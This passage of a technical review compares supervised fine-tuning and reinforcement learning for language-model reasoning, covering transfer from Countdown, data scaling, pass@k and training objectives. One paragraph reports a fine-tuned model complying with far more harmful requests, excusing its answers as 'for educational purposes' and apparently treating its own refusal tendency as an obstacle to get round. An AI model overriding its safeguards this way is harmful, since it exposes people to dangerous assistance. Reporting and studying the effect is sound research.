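(The paper gives the base model's GPQA-Diamond score as 44.1% here and 41.8% in its appendix. The gain is about 20 points either way.)

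The Countdown result is the most surprising. Chu and colleagues saw SFT collapse under a new card rule in nearly the same game, using examples that gave only the answer. SFT on Countdown examples with long reasoning almost tripled the model's score in competition mathematics and raised its science score by nine points. Countdown involves no geometry, algebra or chemistry, so the model must have known these subjects already. It could still pick up a procedure from the game, which is to try something, check it, and go back if it fails. Ren and colleagues argue that this procedure is what generalises. An advocate of the format claim could accept the same result and call the procedure a format, since it draws on knowledge already in the base model.

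The transfer also needs a capable model. InternLM2.5-20B has more weights than Qwen3-14B but is weaker at mathematics, and training on Countdown raised its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Within the Qwen3 family, Ren and colleagues trained four sizes on the long mathematics solutions, and the larger models gained more. The smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500, while its answers grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800. In one answer it found the right candidates early, then copied the wording of careful checking without doing any, repeating "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

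That description is a little too harsh on the smallest model overall, since its score on MMLU-Pro rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. The broad pattern still resembles what Wei and colleagues saw with FLAN, though the minimum model size is now much smaller. Ren and colleagues also compared how well the largest and smallest trained models predicted the teacher's solutions. The largest model's advantage was concentrated on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning moves on or changes course.

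Training on long mathematics solutions also had an unwanted effect. On a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-14B's rate of full compliance rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the final solutions alone raised it to only 23.3%. The model often began with a warning, wrote that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then answered. Ren and colleagues suggest that it treated its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle to work around. If so, persistence in solving problems generalised to harmful requests.

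### Eight answers to every problem

RL usually has more answers per problem to learn from than SFT. Hou and colleagues removed this difference by enlarging the SFT data. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each of about 17,400 mathematics problems. They took SFT answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that the RL run produced. They sampled each model up to 128 times per problem and kept one correct answer, which gave 15,607 examples from Qwen3-14B and 14,512 from the RL-trained model.

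They then enlarged the SFT data in steps to match what RL had used:

1. One correct answer for each problem that the model solved at least once during RL gives about 10,000 examples.
2. As many correct answers to each problem as RL had produced gives about 39,000.
3. Adding wrong answers until the total matches gives about 138,000, of which 71% are wrong.

With 39,000 examples, SFT scored almost as well as RL on the twelve tests outside mathematics. With 138,000, it matched RL, but only when most of the answers came from the RL-trained model. The table gives average scores on those tests. The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

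| Who wrote the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Using nearly nine times as much data from Qwen3-14B added less than two points. Both sources brought SFT to about the level of RL in mathematics, at least with one answer per problem, so the choice of source mostly affected performance outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues suggest that answers closer to the model's own way of writing are easier to learn from without side effects, which is one of several theories about on-policy data.

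They also conclude that a good mixture makes SFT generalise better than RL, but the evidence is thin, and a tie is the safer reading. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error, and that error doesn't include the variation between training runs, which they did not measure. The best proportion from the RL-trained model also varied, from 70% with the small datasets to 90% with the large ones. It was 50% on a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the mixture scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL.

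Training on more data also takes more computing. To control for this, Hou and colleagues trained on the 39,000 correct answers three times, which takes nearly as much computing as one pass over the full 138,000. The model did worse than with the full set. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition beats variety, but their examples were much longer and harder to fit, and even in their study, 20,000 examples beat 2,500 when both got eight passes. Repetition probably helps until the model has learned the examples, after which further improvement requires new ones.

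Hou and colleagues suggest that extra answers to the same problems help because they include rare solution methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer, found 138 in all, and counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132. Some of that rise is automatic, because the threshold stayed fixed while the dataset grew eightfold. A better test was to remove answers that used rare methods from the training data. The resulting SFT model used rare methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model whose training data included them.

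They support this with a proof about a very small transformer. Each question has $K$ correct methods, one common in the SFT data and the others rare. After one training step, SFT handles new questions that need a method with a frequency of at least $1/\log K$, but gives the right answer at most half the time if the frequency is $1/K$ or less. RL learns all $K$ methods equally well. However, the toy model starts out equally likely to use each method, whereas a real base model starts out much more likely to use some than others. The toy model's reward is also the same for every method, so RL's equal success across methods follows almost directly from the set-up.

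### Who wrote the examples

The long reasoning in these studies came from models that had learned it at least partly through reinforcement learning (RL). Qwen3-32B, which wrote the solutions for both Huan and Ren, and Qwen3-14B belong to a family that Alibaba trained with RL or distilled from models trained that way. DeepSeek R1, the alternative teacher, also learned through RLVR. Hou and colleagues got their best results from a model that had just finished RL on the same problems. Lin and colleagues made SFT generalise in Sokoban and the card game using chain-of-thought examples that also came from an RL-trained model. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL on each task, sampled sixteen answers to every prompt and discarded the wrong ones.

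The experiments therefore show that SFT can pass on reasoning that generalises, but not that such reasoning could have arisen without RL. A developer who already has an RL-trained model may not care about this distinction, but it matters for deciding what each stage contributes. If RL produces a way of reasoning and SFT copies it into another model, then the SFT loss function doesn't prevent generalisation, but the reasoning still came from RL.

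The selection of examples also borrows from RL. Huan, Ren and Lin all kept only answers that a program had found to be correct, the same check that provides the reward in RLVR. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less than which model wrote the answers. Most of the answers in their largest datasets were wrong, yet SFT on those from the RL-trained model still matched RL. When they replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones, the average score barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.4. Many of the wrong answers were sound until near the end, and Qwen3-32B judged the intermediate steps fully or mostly correct in 91% of a sample.

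The human-written solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment serve as a control because no RL-trained model helped produce them. Training on them lowered scores on all three reasoning tests outside mathematics, but they were also short and sometimes skipped steps, so the result doesn't show that good examples depend on RL. Models may also learn more easily from text that reads like their own, which would put human-written solutions at a disadvantage. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes work by Chandra and colleagues in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model could teach more than examples made by hand, even when the paraphrase contained errors.

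In two cases, SFT generalised from examples produced without RL. FLAN used existing datasets to fine-tune a model that had only been pretrained. The Sokoban experiment with varied prompts and no written reasoning used moves found by breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that tries all short sequences before longer ones. Examples made without RL can therefore teach a model to take on unseen tasks and to obey a changed rule. There is still no such case of long reasoning spreading from mathematics to science and programming.

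One test would be to train a base model on its own correct answers, with no RL-trained teacher. Yu and colleagues describe several methods that build SFT data partly in this way, mainly to avoid damaging abilities the model already has. This training would still depend on checking answers for correctness, and repeated rounds of sampling, checking and retraining come close to reinforcement learning.

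### Nine per cent on a ten-option test

The base model's scores are a further weakness in Hou and colleagues' results. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before any training, no better than guessing. Ren and colleagues prompted the same base model to put the letter of its chosen option in a box, and it scored 34.8%. They used a sample of the questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but sampling can't explain a gap of 25 points. The model probably knew many of the answers but gave them in a form that Hou and colleagues' scorer could not parse.

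RL raised the score to 45.7%, a gain of 36.5 points from 9.2%, or 11 points from 34.8%. By this rough estimate, more than two-thirds of RL's apparent gain in reasoning on MMLU-Pro was the model learning to present its answer properly. MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and the planning test ACPBench together account for four-fifths of RL's average gain on the twelve tests, and the base model scored very low on the first two (9.2% and 10.9%). On five of the other tests, RL changed the score by a point or less.

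The same problem affects the comparison with SFT. Here are the scores with one correct answer per problem. The last column leaves out MMLU-Pro and its offshoot MMLU-Pro+.

| Model | All twelve tests | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Other ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, answers from RL-trained model | 38.7 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
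| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |

Without those two tests, RL's lead over the best SFT model shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2, and its lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers shrinks from 8.9 to 3.0. These scores suggest that SFT with a single answer per problem already generalised to other subjects almost as well as RL, and mainly failed to put its multiple-choice answers in the expected form. If so, some of what the 138,000 samples added was practice with that form. Nobody has confirmed this inference by reading the answers, but it weakens both the case that RL generalises better and the case that SFT needs as many samples as RL to match it.

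Some of Ren and colleagues' gains may also come from better answer formatting. GPQA-Diamond has four options, so guessing gives 25%. InternLM2.5-20B and Google's Gemma3-27B-Base both started below that, with the first rising from 20.9% to 41.4% and the second from 8.2% to 50.3%. Their main result is less open to this doubt. Qwen3-14B-Base already scored above 40% on GPQA-Diamond and above 60% on MMLU-Pro before training, so it was giving usable answers to many of the questions. Better formatting could explain part of its 20-point gain in science, but probably not most of it.

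## Whether later training adds abilities or selects existing ones

The transfer from Countdown to competition mathematics may reflect a new skill or only a format, depending on how one defines those terms. LIMA states the superficial alignment hypothesis without defining "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so researchers have had to choose their own measurements, and their answers have differed depending on the choice.

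### Scores that keep rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a model should need only a small number of examples to reach its best score on a task. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of four kinds of task: school mathematics, programming, following instructions, and questions that need two steps of recall. One of the recall questions asks what government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, so the model has to identify Shirley Temple first and then her post.

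Scores kept rising. The score $P$ and the number of examples $D$ roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the fitted values are $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The formula gives scores of 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Ten times as many examples therefore multiply the score by 1.35. In programming, where $b$ is 23.43, the same increase multiplies the score by only 1.10. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since it predicts a perfect mathematics score at about 280,000 examples.

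GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers to mathematics and two-step questions by type of error. Format stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

Training on general chat examples was a poor substitute for training on the task. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the mathematics test problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer on 84.4% of the test problems and the other model's on 0.24%. A preference test like LIMA's would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for mathematics.

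Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether SFT can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and wrote a two-step question about each. One question asks for the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. Answering it requires a new fact (Miley Cyrus) and an old one (Billy Ray Cyrus). The table shows the percentage of these questions each model answered correctly.

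| Model | No new facts | After SFT on the new facts | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| After SFT on older two-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

SFT on the new facts helped both models, so pretraining isn't the only source of usable knowledge. LIMA allows for some exceptions, since it says that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining. The results also give little support to the claim that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb facts through SFT. The practised model's lead grew from 15 points to 18, and a three-point change on 100 questions could easily be chance.

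Practice helped much more when the fact was in the prompt, doubling the gain from 22 points to 44. Some of that advantage probably came from learning to answer questions at all. After SFT on LIMA's general examples, the base model scored 48 with the fact in the prompt, although it had not practised two-step questions.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues answered this criticism in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* with a definition from information theory. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

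$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can run the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, examples for fine-tuning, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights). Each has a length in bits, so researchers can compare them directly.

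An example with mostly invented numbers shows how the count works. The program uses the model's own predictions to compress the text it stores, so a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a 50% chance takes 1 bit, and one with a 0.1% chance takes about 10. Suppose the program stores ten solved problems of 100 tokens each, at an average of 2 bits per token. The problems take 2,000 bits, and the script that unpacks them, fine-tunes the model and runs it takes about 2,800 more. If the fine-tuned model scores 60%, the complexity at 60% is at most about 4,800 bits. If the only known way to reach 75% is an adapter with a million 16-bit weights, the best bound at 75% is about 16 million bits. Whether a task looks superficial can therefore depend on the score chosen.

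Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none scored above 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve it substantially.

Reaching a pretrained model's best score usually took a much longer program. Olmo 3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach 67.6% on GSM8K and 25 million to reach 68.5% on IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. On this measure, post-training shortens the program needed to reach a good score that pretraining already made possible. It also raised the best score itself, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for the smaller SmolLM3.

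All these lengths are upper bounds, because no general method can find the shortest program, and the bounds can be very loose. SmolLM3's best score before post-training took 50 billion bits, about the size of the whole model. Both models also saw training data for these two tests during post-training, which is a simpler partial explanation for the fall that followed.

A short program can be hard to find, just as a safe's combination is only a few digits but may take a long time to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the work of producing it. Their fine-tuning examples for IFEval came from a model trained with RLVR, and that model's training doesn't count towards the length. Low complexity shows that the pretrained model was missing little information, but the model might never have produced the behaviour without help.

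The two papers can both be right because they measure different things. Raghavendra and colleagues count any rise in score beyond the first few examples as evidence of a new capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the amount of information that adaptation adds with the amount that pretraining supplies. For Olmo 3 7B on IFEval, adaptation adds about 3 megabytes, compared with 23.7 terabytes of pretraining text. Scores can keep rising through thousands of examples even though the total information added stays tiny. For a developer deciding whether to collect more examples, the rise in scores is the more useful measure.

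### Many attempts at the same problem

RLVR raises the same question, and researchers usually study it by letting a model try each problem many times. If the original model sometimes solves a problem, RL may only have made the solution more frequent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. An estimate from exactly $k$ samples is noisy, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct answers, and compute

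$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If two of ten samples are correct and $k = 3$, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%. The final score is the average over all problems.

The ranking of two models can depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second leads by 50% to 5% on a single attempt. The first is ahead from 14 attempts onwards, and with 64 attempts it solves about 96% of the problems on average.

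Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar crossover in real models. They tested RL-trained models and their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models generally overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

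They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tracked its progress. The scores are percentages, with the score for one attempt before the slash and the score for 256 attempts after it.

| Training | Problems used in training | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
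| 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Accuracy on single attempts improved greatly, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell slightly. On the new Omni-MATH problems, the 5-point fall is about 43 of 821 problems. Yue and colleagues write that base models score higher at large $k$ on all benchmarks. This is a little too strong, because the models trained with each of the six RL algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at $k = 256$.

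Results on individual problems also suggest that RL training selects abilities the base model already has. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

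SFT on a stronger model's answers had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, beat its base model at every $k$. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then compared both models with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which was trained with RL after the same SFT. On 60 competition problems with up to 640 attempts each, SFT raised pass@k, but RL did not raise it further and sharply reduced the variety of answers.

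Deng and colleagues also found that each stage made some problems solvable and others unsolvable. Chance probably explains part of that, because a model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts may miss it on the next test. The 8,192-token answer limit may also have cut off some long solutions.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the heading "SFT explores, RL compresses" for this dispute, which is nearly the reverse of "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". But here too an RL-trained model wrote the SFT examples, so SFT may only have passed on that model's abilities.

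### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on 64% of problems. With that many attempts, a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem by reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. Under the stricter count, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to $k = 1{,}024$. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base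 model's training data ended.

The lead was much less clear on two easier tests, where the base model needed only a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The language model used as a judge may have been biased towards the orderly reasoning of an RL-trained model, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand.

They also offer a proof that rewarding only the final answer favours sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the lower chance for unsound reasoning, $p$ the share of samples with sound reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of samples, GRPO gives sound reasoning an average advantage of

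$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

which is positive, while the average for unsound reasoning is negative. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.26, and sound reasoning earns 0.64 more than that. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more frequent. But this is also what selection would do, and the result doesn't explain how a model could learn reasoning that never appears in its samples.

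Guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On a version of AIME 2024 without easily guessed problems, they found one for 5 of 6, a sample too small to outweigh the larger comparison by Wen and colleagues. The starting models also caught up in programming, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting result for another model, AceReason-Nemotron, which kept its lead on newer programming problems at large $k$.

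### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues tracked pass@k in runs of 450 steps, and longer training might find solutions that short training misses. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that prolonged RL uncovered strategies that the base model could not reach even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes got worse, so its developers sampled more answers per problem instead. Yue and colleagues had tried this on a smaller scale, raising the number of answers from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

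Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that much of what a short RL run adds is the required answer format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and scored its answers strictly, requiring the result to be in a set wrapper, and leniently, without that requirement. Short training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less.

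They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that RL had strengthened. Most of these features concerned step breaks, mathematical symbols and the edges of formulas. Adding them to the original model's activations, with no RL, gave a strict score of 19.2%. But when Du and colleagues continued RL for 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training had improved the mathematics as well as the presentation.

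Ordinary RLVR has difficulty with problems that a model never solves. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, all the rewards equal the group's average of 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, ran SFT on about 20 solutions by the teacher, and then applied RL.

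Combining the teacher's examples with RL raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while about 38 previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's examples without RL, so the gain could come from either or from the combination.

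The effect of plain RL also varied widely between models around the average of −0.5. According to the reported scores, it raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. The rise is an uncertain counterexample to the view that plain RL never extends what a model can solve, because some starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge solutions, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 at the first attempt in this experiment. A length limit or a problem with answer format may have hidden abilities that the models already had.

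*Select and Improve* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it controls which strategies a model learns during SFT. Some models saw only forward reasoning, some only backward reasoning, and some a mixture, all on short problems. RL extended each model's skill to longer problems, but models with one strategy stopped improving at about 50–60%. Models with both did better because RL taught them which strategy suited each problem. They had already learned both strategies during SFT, but whether solving longer problems with a familiar strategy counts as a new ability again depends on the definition.

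### Generalising without a new ability

In these experiments, RLVR mostly made existing solutions more reliable, and sometimes lost rare ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that such losses matter in systems that try many answers and use an external tool to pick the correct one. Reliability matters more for a user who gets a single answer. The evidence that longer training or a little outside help can add new abilities is promising but less secure. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so it doesn't establish a limit on RL itself.

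None of this evidence covers preference optimisation, because pass@k needs answers that a program can check. The closest evidence for RLHF and DPO is that summaries and stories become less varied after training, but this doesn't show which problems a model could solve.

A model can generalise well even if training adds no ability. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, 150 steps of RL on Omni-MATH more than doubled the single-attempt score on MATH500 but hardly changed the score with 256 attempts. The improvement carried over to a different set of problems, almost all of which the base model could already solve occasionally. RL could therefore generalise better than SFT even if it only selects existing solutions. SFT can add solutions from a stronger model, but this does not show that the fine-tuned model will perform well when a rule changes.

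## Why the two kinds of training might generalise differently

SFT and reinforcement learning both make some answers more probable at the expense of others, but they differ in which answers they favour and how strongly. Writing both updates in the same form makes this difference precise and helps to explain how SFT can damage behaviour that was already correct.

### The reward hidden in supervised fine-tuning

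With a reward $r(x,y)$ for each sampled answer $y$, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Moving the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more probable, and the reward scales that answer's contribution to the update. SFT moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$, where $y^\star$ is the example answer, without sampling any answers from the model.

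Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT update as reinforcement learning. Imagine sampling from the model and ignoring everything except exact copies of the example. Such copies may be very rare, so each one has to count for more, by a factor of one over its probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

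The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^\star]$ equals 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. The fraction takes the place of the reward, so SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which an exact copy of the example receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta$ and every other answer receives zero, even if it is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own way, A, with probability 0.30. A teacher has written a different correct answer, B, to which the model gives probability 0.001. The remaining 0.699 goes to wrong answers. Suppose also that each whole answer has its own adjustable score (a logit), and that a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $p_y$ is the probability of answer $y$, SFT on B pushes the logit of $y$ by $\mathbf{1}[y=B] - p_y$. Reinforcement learning pushes it by $p_y(r_y - \bar r)$, where $r_y$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\bar r$ is the average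 reward. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, $\bar r$ is 0.301.

| Answer | Probability | Push from SFT on B | Push from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.21 |
| B, correct | 0.001 | +0.999 | +0.0007 |
| Wrong answers, total | 0.699 | −0.699 | −0.21 |

SFT lowers the probability of A exactly as it would for a wrong answer that was equally likely. RL strengthens A and hardly changes B, because with eight samples per prompt, B would appear in fewer than one group in a hundred.

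The RL column assumes a reward that is always correct, as in RLVR. If a reward model assigned full reward to a well-written wrong answer with probability 0.20, RLHF would push that answer up by 0.10.

Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weak generalisation to the $1/\pi_\theta$ term, because it can produce excessively large gradients. In the worked example, however, the push on B's logit can never exceed 1, since the huge reward only makes up for how rarely the model would sample B. The more notable difference seems to be that SFT pushes B about 1,400 times as hard as RL does and gives A no credit.

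### Weighting each token by its probability

Wu and colleagues' dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) corrects the hidden reward by multiplying the SFT loss by the model's current probability for the example, which cancels the $1/\pi_\theta$. Applied to whole answers, DFT would push B up by 0.001 and A down by 0.0003. The update no longer gives extra weight to improbable answers, but it still pushes A down because only an exact copy is rewarded.

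Pushes this small teach almost nothing. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers, the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.9% to 15.8%. So they apply the weight to each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

The operator sg makes the training software treat the weight as a constant. For a token with probability $p$, SFT pushes the logit up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and DFT by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, these factors are 0.5 for SFT and 0.25 for DFT. At $p = 0.01$, they are 0.99 and about 0.01. DFT therefore strengthens tokens that already have moderate probability but has little effect on very unlikely ones.

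Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. These are average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on about 140,000 of its own correct answers. It scored 24.0% with ordinary SFT on these answers and 35.4% with DFT, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 23.2% for DPO.

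The gains are large for a one-line change, but the tests were all mathematics, like the training data, so they give little evidence about how DFT performs when the rules change. The scoring may also overstate DFT's improvement. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness, and found that DFT pushes token probabilities towards the extremes. A model with more extreme probabilities makes fewer random errors when it samples, even if its best answer is no better than before.

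DFT failed where the model had something new to learn. On the factual questions of Natural Questions, SFT raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of an unfamiliar fact, and DFT gives such tokens less weight in training. DFT therefore makes SFT more like RL, without needing preferences or a reward model: it favours what the model already does, and so is worse at teaching it anything new.

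### The two directions of KL divergence

Another common explanation starts from the fact that KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With $\pi^\star$ as the target and $\pi_\theta$ as the model in training, the two versions are

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right] \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^\star(y)}\right]$$

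As Lambert explains, the forward KL divergence averages over answers from the target, while the reverse averages over answers from the model. SFT minimises the forward divergence from its training data, because its loss equals that divergence plus a constant. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence from the exact solution of its objective, which is the SFT model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

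Suppose the target distribution gives answers A and B equal probability and wrong answers only 0.1% in total. A model that nearly always answers A has a forward KL divergence of 2.8 and a reverse KL divergence of 0.7. For a model that gives A and B a quarter each and is wrong half the time, the forward divergence is 0.7 and the reverse is 2.8. Forward KL is high when a model rarely gives an answer that is likely under the target, and reverse KL is high when it often gives answers that are unlikely under the target. People therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a peak in the distribution.

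On this account RL ought to forget more than SFT, since a mode-seeking method can lose a whole peak. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen group that retrained only a model's final layer) found the opposite in language models and used a simulation to look for the reason. The target had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and reverse KL lost slightly more overlap with the old peak than forward KL did (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other nearly intact. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap, because its samples all came from the new task and drew probability away from the old peak.

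A language model's distribution surely has more than one peak, so the simulation with two curves is the better analogy. But in that simulation, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, so the direction of the divergence doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what it learned. The two methods also have different targets. In the example with the teacher, SFT's target is B alone, while RL's ideal solution keeps A 300 times as likely as B. That difference would remain whichever direction of the divergence was used.

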